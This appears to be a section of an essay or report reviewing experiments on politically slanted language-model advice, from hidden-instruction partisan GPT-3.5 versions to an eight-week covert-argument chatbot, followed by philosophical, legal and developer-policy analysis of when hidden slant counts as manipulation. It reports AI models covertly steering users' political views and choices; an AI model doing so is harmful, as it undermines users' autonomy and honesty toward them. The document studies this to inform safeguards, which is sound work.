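In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The liberal and conservative versions got their slant from hidden instructions added to every message, and participants didn't know that a model might be biased. Each participant did two tasks, sending at least three messages per task and about five on average.

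In the first task, people learned about two obscure subjects by talking to a model, and gave their opinion on each before and after the conversation. One was a subject liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law, and the other was one conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The table gives the odds of a larger conservative shift as a multiple of the odds for people who talked to the neutral model. Results in brackets were not statistically significant.

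| Participants and model | Conservative subject | Liberal subject |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, liberal model | 0.43 | (1.01) |
| Democrats, conservative model | 2.66 | 4.22 |
| Republicans, liberal model | 0.45 | (1.22) |
| Republicans, conservative model | (1.21) | 4.14 |

The conservative model moved Democrats to the right on both the conservative and the liberal subjects, and the liberal model moved Republicans to the left on the conservative subjects. On the liberal subjects, the neutral model had already moved people of both parties to the left, so the liberal model may have had little room to move them further.

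The second task is closer to advice. Participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a plan, got the model's feedback, discussed it with the model and submitted a final plan. Nearly half asked the model for its opinion. The table shows, in percentage points of the budget, how people's plans changed after they talked to a model slanted toward the other side.

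| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved about 8% of the money towards the other party's priorities after a short chat. These are changes from each person's own first plan, so some might have happened with a neutral model too. Compared with the neutral group, four of the eight changes were statistically significant: education and veterans for the Democrats, and education and public safety for the Republicans.

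The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but differed in emphasis. The conservative version emphasized the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal version emphasized a more equitable society. A model could express a stance implicitly this way, but these models also leaned explicitly. On a standard political quiz, the neutral version refused to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6%, and the liberal version on none. Anyone who had asked the partisan versions for their views would have found the bias at once, so the experiment is better evidence about an openly partisan adviser than about one whose essays stay neutral.

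### With and without an instruction to argue

Language models usually succeed at persuading people when researchers tell them to. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But training a model on survey answers doesn't involve telling it to persuade anyone.

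Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, separated the effect of instructing a model to argue for one side from the effect of its existing lean. For each of four subjects (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes), they picked the models whose survey answers leaned furthest left and furthest right. Each of 1,523 Americans said whether they supported one proposal per subject, usually after a three-minute chat about it with a model and otherwise without any chat. In some chats, the researchers told the model to argue for one side. In others, they told it only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Other chats used a balanced model.

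Across all the chats with left- and right-leaning models, people shifted towards the model's position by an average of 3.5 percentage points. For comparison, the studies of campaign advertising that Aldahoul and colleagues cite found effects on vote choice of 0.7 to 2.3 points. The instruction to argue added 10.6 points, and without it the effect was −0.2 points. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the instruction accounts for all of the average effect. For the uninstructed models, the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect that they had declared meaningful in advance, which is evidence against an effect of that size or larger.

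This is the best evidence that a model can lean in its survey answers without changing users' opinions. But the lean may have been weak or absent in the conversations. When Aldahoul and colleagues put 883 real users' political questions to five newer models, judges labelled most of each model's answers neutral. The conversations also gave a hidden lean little opportunity to show, because a model can discuss a tax proposal for three minutes without recommending anything, whereas the car buyer's request calls for a recommendation.

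Language models with an obvious political lean have changed people's views without being told to persuade them. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had voters discuss the upcoming American election with three models that consistently presented views favouring Joe Biden. After five exchanges, 24% of the people who had started out neutral supported Biden.

Aldahoul and colleagues, who ran the larger experiment, found that people shifted their views less when the model argued against their own party, whereas Fisher and colleagues found large shifts in such cases. The choice of topics could explain the difference. Most Americans already have a view on gun control, but few have one on covenant marriage, and many decisions that people bring to a chatbot are more like covenant marriage in this respect.

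### Eight weeks of covert argument

A single conversation can't show how using a slanted model every day affects someone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used the same chatbot unmodified. A third group did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

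| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, so someone who mostly wanted recipes and help with emails would have seen little or no argument. This limit on its influence is realistic, which is one reason to take the result seriously. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds many studies in which models persuade people better than experts do, but no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments. A one-point shift would be hard to detect there, though.

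Even open persuasion mostly faded in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where the effect of talking to a model fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points in a follow-up in September 2026. But other effects have lasted for weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations designed to weaken people's political views lowered their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, while conversations designed to strengthen them had no such effect.

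The eight-week experiment measured opinions about a policy, but advice can change what people do without changing their opinions. If a slanted model recommends the electric hatchback, the buyer may order it that afternoon. He will then own a different car for ten years, whatever he thinks of the carbon tax. People tend to ask for advice when they are about to choose, so it matters less if the effect on their opinions later fades.

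### Advice on a real donation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without a discussion. The 572 participants include those who served as advisers.

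| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, even though people rated ChatGPT's advice as far more convincing and its character as far more trustworthy than the human advisers'. The result doesn't rule out a modest effect, since the reported figures imply a 95% interval of about £10 less to £1 more for ChatGPT's advice compared with no advice. The experiment also didn't test deliberately slanted advice, so it can't show whether people would have resisted it.

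When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the £97 prize, it gave all of it to charity in 20 of 20 attempts, including when they prompted it as an adviser. Its preference for donating was much weaker in conversation. The donations it suggested to users, when it suggested any, averaged about £37, almost the same as those human advisers suggested. Slama and colleagues found a near-perfect match between preferences and donation advice, but their users gave no reason to favour either option. Here the users wanted to keep most of the money, and the model apparently accommodated them.

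Adapting to the user in this way would also weaken the effect of a trained opinion. A voter who talks about buses for five minutes before asking for a recommendation may get advice based more on buses, and less on the carbon tax, than if she had asked in one line.

### Values after a conversation without advice

A model can influence people even when it recommends nothing. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, one at a time, and asked them to write advice for the person facing each. One was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where a partner was happy. Three-quarters of the participants discussed only the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the model to act as a thinking partner, and not to promote any value or recommend a decision. The rest of the participants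 read a fixed text, written by the same models, that set out the considerations in the dilemma.

After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values, with answers from 1 to 6. In simplified form, the main measure was

personal focus = average rating of personal values − average rating of social values

Personal values include achievement and independence, and social values include security and care for others. Someone who averages 4.2 on personal values and 4.6 on social values scores −0.4, about where participants began.

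Talking to a model raised the score by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than reading the text did. All three models shifted scores in the same direction. People then spent about six minutes on another dilemma without AI, and by the end of it the difference was close to zero.

The direction of the shift suggests that the models' own lean caused it, because the models that chose between options in Reddit dilemmas also favoured growth over connection. But the experiment can't establish this. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading, and spending more time on someone's career problem might be enough to make ambition seem important. If copies trained towards personal values and copies trained towards social values moved people in opposite directions, the lean would have to be the cause.

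Participants borrowed words and ideas from their conversation with the model when they wrote their advice. The advice matched their own conversation more closely than another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which option people recommended, so it isn't clear whether the brief change in values altered any decision. It could have, because people wrote their advice immediately after the chat.

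### Whether users can protect themselves

People may be less on guard with a chatbot than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think of an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it.

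A specific warning can reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), chatbots argued for 60 British policy positions, and telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60, by an estimated 2 points or more. Labelling the chatbot as AI made little difference. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing a bias protected people. Only 54% of those who talked to a partisan model recognised that it was biased, and they shifted about as much as the others. This is weaker evidence, because the groups were small and people weren't randomly assigned to them. Rahman and colleagues summarise research on writing with a slanted model, in which warnings also failed to reduce the model's influence.

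When survey training leaves a model with a stance, there may be nobody to warn users about it. The developer who checked the essays believes that the model is neutral, and users can't learn its stance on carbon taxes from a general notice that they are talking to an AI.

### A small tilt shared by many users

Survey training would probably leave a weaker slant than most of these experiments used. No instruction tells the model to win an argument, the stance matters mainly when the options are close, and the model may set it aside to suit the user. For people who have no strong preference, the effect on choices is roughly

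change in choices = recommendation shift × share of users who follow the advice

If the stance moves recommendations by 10 percentage points and one user in ten does whatever the model recommends, choices move by 1 point. By the formula used earlier for the number of answers, an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect that change, so one of ordinary size would probably miss it.

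A 1-point change can still affect many votes. Suppose that 100,000 undecided voters in a statewide election ask the same model which of two candidates to vote for, and 10,000 of them follow its recommendation. Without the stance, the model recommends each candidate half the time, so each gets 5,000 of these votes. If the stance makes it recommend the pro-tax candidate 60% of the time, she gets 6,000 and her opponent gets 4,000, a lead of 2,000 votes.

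Now let the same 10,000 people follow the advice of 10,000 different friends. Each friend leans as strongly as the model does, but half lean one way and half the other. Most of the leans cancel, and chance typically leaves one candidate ahead by only about

√10,000 = 100 votes

The difference grows as more people ask for advice. With 100 times as many followers, the lead from the shared tilt grows to 200,000 votes, while the typical lead from the friends grows to 1,000.

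In an election with 3 million voters, a lead of 2,000 votes is less than a tenth of a percentage point and would decide only a very close race. Political advertising also has a small effect, which *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two persuasion studies, puts at less than one point of vote choice. The commentary notes that shifts of this size can matter a great deal in close races.

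The model would have less effect if it named no candidate, which was ChatGPT's usual practice before the 2026 midterms, because voters would have no recommendation to follow. It could also tilt its advice less when voters said what they cared about. Rival models could offset one another. If 60% of the followers used the tilted model and 40% used one with an equal tilt the other way, the lead would fall from 2,000 votes to 400. That requires models that lean in different directions, and in the Japanese election several of them favoured the same party.

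Offsetting tilts protect the election result more than they protect the voters. In that last case, every follower still receives advice with a 10-point tilt, and some vote for a candidate they would otherwise have rejected.

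## When a hidden slant in advice counts as manipulation

If slanted advice is manipulation, someone has wronged the people who received it and may have broken the law. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation requires, so it helps to test their accounts on one case. Suppose survey training has made a model favour a carbon tax, but its essays are neutral. Among voters whose stated concerns favour two candidates equally, the original model recommended the pro-tax candidate to 50 in every 100, and the trained model recommends her to 55. If the training only changed recommendations in her favour, it accounts for 5 of those 55, and no voter can tell whether their own recommendation is one of the five.

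### Whose intention counts

Many definitions of manipulation require intent, and the obvious place to look for it is the company that trained the model. If the company chose the survey answers to win votes for climate policy, and kept the essays neutral so that nobody would notice, the result is manipulation under almost any definition. A company that only wanted to predict how climate campaigners answer polls did not intend to influence votes. It is harder to judge a company that trained the model for polling, saw the five-point tilt in a test, and released the model as a voting adviser anyway.

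*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, as long as they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. This description fits the company that ignored its own test, but it fits the polling company only if failing to test the advice was reckless. That is hard to argue while no published study appears to have run the full test.

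Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about minds. One definition they describe, based on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. The carbon-tax model had an alternative, since it could have named the other candidate. But it gets no information about how the voter voted, and its training doesn't reward it for votes, so under this definition the model itself doesn't intend to influence the election.

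*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that lawyers could instead look to the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the effects that someone could have foreseen, as in negligence. The product's purpose is to help the voter choose, and the voter wants advice about schools and buses, so neither explains the slant. Foreseeability is more promising, because Dierking and colleagues found that a slant trained through fixed options carries over to free prose. A company can therefore hardly claim that wider effects were unforeseeable, though whether it should have expected an effect on voting advice is still debatable.

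### Influence the voter can't see

Other accounts focus on what the influenced person can see. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". The tilt is covert, and the neutral essays make it harder to notice.

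It is less clear that the tilt targets or exploits anything. It mainly affects undecided voters, but nobody singled them out, and being undecided isn't a flaw in someone's reasoning. The tilt might instead exploit voters' trust in an adviser that seems neutral. A company would be exploiting that trust if it knew about the tilt and made the essays neutral to win it, but not if it wanted neutral essays for their own sake.

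The main reason to object to hidden influence doesn't depend on targeting, though. If the voter knew that her adviser favoured carbon taxes, she could allow for it, as she would with a friend who campaigns for the Greens. If she doesn't know, a company's choice of survey answers affects a decision she believes is all her own. Susser and colleagues consider this loss of autonomy a deeper harm than any economic loss. She loses that autonomy whatever the company intended, and even if the pro-tax candidate turns out to be better for her local schools.

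Hiddenness isn't a perfect test of manipulation either. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out that guilt trips are a classic form of manipulation, although the victim often sees exactly what is going on. Influence can also be hidden without seeming manipulative. A waiter who always mentions the fish first, out of habit, probably sells more fish without the diners noticing, but few people would call him manipulative. Another philosophical account defines manipulation as careless influence, whether or not it is hidden. Under that definition, a company that sells voting advice without ever testing it would probably count as manipulative.

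### Incentives and harm

Carroll and colleagues treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate axes of manipulation instead of settling on one definition. Separating these makes it easier to see what is unusual about survey training.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward, or lowers its loss, during training. In survey training, the loss depends only on the survey answers, so changing a voter's mind does not lower it. By contrast, if a model is trained on users' ratings of its political advice, and people rate advice more highly once it has persuaded them, the training rewards persuasion and the model may get better at it. Survey training could tilt a model's advice, but it does not reward making that tilt more persuasive. Carroll and colleagues warn against looking only at the objective, because models can also learn manipulation by imitating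 their training data. Survey answers, however, contain opinions rather than examples of manipulation.

Harm is harder to judge. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The two candidates were level on everything the voter said she cared about, so by her own criteria she loses almost nothing when the recommendation switches. A small stance affects close decisions most, and in those the person advised has the least to lose. The losing candidate and her supporters may lose a great deal in a tight race, but calling that a harm means taking a side on the carbon tax.

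An unintended tilt is covert, but it has no incentive or visible intent behind it. It is more like a hidden defect than manipulation, at least until the company learns about it. If the company then releases the model without a warning, it is choosing to influence voters in a way they can't see, and "manipulation" fits much better.

### The reply that no advice is neutral

A company might reply that all advice carries values, so a tilt of five points is unremarkable. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) set out the argument behind this reply in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that no point between left and right is neutral, because a moderate view is also a political position, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Models learn from text and ratings that contain people's biases, and even a model that is neutral on average can slant individual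 answers. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict all the consequences of an answer.

They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways developers can still approximate it. The table applies each to the voter's request.

| Approximation | What the voter would get | Main drawback |
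|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No recommendation | Unhelpful, and slanted if the model refuses only one side |
| Avoidance | Related facts, but no direct answer | Frustrating, and facts can imply a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The case for each candidate | Long, and someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | A recommendation with its lean labelled | The slant can still sway her |
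| Uniform neutrality | The same answer whatever her background | Less control for the user |
| Reflective neutrality | A model that shares her politics | No impartial treatment of other views |
| System transparency | A description of the model's overall lean | The advice stays slanted |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leans | Harder to interpret |

A trained tilt could pass one of these tests perfectly. The formal condition for uniform neutrality is

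M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L)

where M is the model's answer to request x, and K and L are two sets of information about the user. A model that tilts every voter's advice by the same five points gives everyone the same answer, so it meets the condition.

The impossibility argument is a good objection to the claim that the original model's 50% was the neutral rate. It doesn't excuse the change to 55%, which researchers can measure without knowing what rate would be neutral. The voter can also object without expecting perfect neutrality, because she asked for advice based on schools and buses, and one in eleven of the pro-tax recommendations depended on something else.

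Disclosure would address much of that complaint, but only if it were specific, and the company would have to find the slant before it could describe it. If she were told, "In our tests, training made this model recommend supporters of a carbon tax 5 points more often," she could ask the model to compare the platforms instead of picking a candidate.

### Rules in the United States and Europe

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets rules for the language models that US federal agencies buy. The memorandum, by the director of the White House budget office, carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Under the rules, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily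 see them.

A developer that trains a model to answer "strongly support" has deliberately put a judgment into the model's survey answers. But if the developer never meant to affect voting advice, it can argue that it didn't intentionally encode a judgment in that advice. An agency could still object that the model isn't a neutral tool, since the part of the rule about neutrality doesn't mention intent.

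The paperwork that agencies must request from vendors is unlikely to supply evidence of a hidden slant. It consists of a use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report biased outputs. Users can't report a five-point tilt, because nobody can see one in a single answer. Agencies may also request the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, but this is optional. Paired prompts could catch the slant in the voter's case but would probably miss it in the car buyer's. Agencies should also avoid requiring vendors to share model weights where practicable, which limits how far agencies can investigate themselves. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The rules lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them, and they don't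 cover a voter using a chatbot at home.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies more widely, banning AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

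An "effect" is enough, so nobody has to have wanted the distortion, but the technique itself must still be purposeful. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, who wrote before the Act was final, interpret "purposeful" through incentives, intent and covertness, and they use intent to exclude systems that manipulate only incidentally. On that reading, the ban would not cover the polling company's model. It might not cover even a deliberate five-point tilt, since the voter can still read both platforms and one changed vote is hard to call significant harm. A regulator would probably have to argue that the electorate as a group was harmed. The Act also has stricter requirements for systems intended to influence how people vote, but a general chatbot is not intended for that.

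### What developers ask of their own models

Developers' own policies are broader than these laws. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec makes objectivity the default, with no exception for accidents, so even an unintended slant would fall short of that standard.

Other rules in earlier versions depend more on purpose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate" the political views of particular people or groups. In one example, a father of two who plans to vote for Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer relevant facts and general arguments for the other candidate, but not persuasion tailored to him, because then anyone could get a tailored message by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. The recommendation the voter received doesn't break this rule, because nobody designed it to change her views. OpenAI also told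 models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". According to McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, this included steering by selective emphasis or omission. That is closer to the carbon-tax case, although a lean left over from survey training isn't really an agenda.

Models don't always follow their developers' rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, now old, against their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but doing well on this visible part of even-handedness evidently doesn't guarantee that a model avoids manipulation.

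A tilt this small would also be hard to detect with OpenAI's political bias test, described earlier. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and roughly five prompts per topic is far too few to tell a 55% rate from a 50% one.

Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude should be even-handed, give balanced information on political questions, and generally not offer unrequested political opinions. The voter requested a recommendation, so that last rule doesn't help her. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This is a good test for a deliberate scheme, but it can't catch a tilt that the model doesn't detect in itself, and a model trained on survey answers may have no way to report how the training changed its advice. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Model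 Spec's emphasis on rules, but both approaches have this gap, and only measuring the advice can close it.

### Letting users choose the slant

If some slant is unavoidable, companies could let users choose it. Hall argues for this in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, written just after the federal memorandum came out. Hall prefers an openly chosen slant because users know it is there. The memorandum allows political judgments that a user has prompted, and Hall worries that companies will respond by guessing each user's politics and quietly adapting to them. Hall expects these guesses to drift towards agreeing with users, as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable.

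Hall built a prototype that first gives a neutral answer and then lets the user put the same question to political personas from a menu. Other designs would show two perspectives side by side, or ask users to choose a persona before they start. His research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer suggests a reason to give the neutral answer first. Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans preferred right-wing answers to left-wing ones, but both groups liked neutral answers most.

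Hall raises several objections himself. Menus are a nuisance, and many users may ignore them. Those who choose a persona in advance may end up in an echo chamber or forget what they chose. A persona can also turn into a caricature. Political groups could write their own, but someone would have to decide which groups to include. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes chatbots, and from a16z crypto, an investment firm.

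A menu also does little about a slant nobody knows about. Hall's personas are instructions added to an ordinary model, so if survey training has slanted that model, the slant may remain under every persona, including the neutral one. A user who chose the neutral persona herself would have even more reason to trust the answer. The car buyer would probably never see the menu, because his question isn't about politics.
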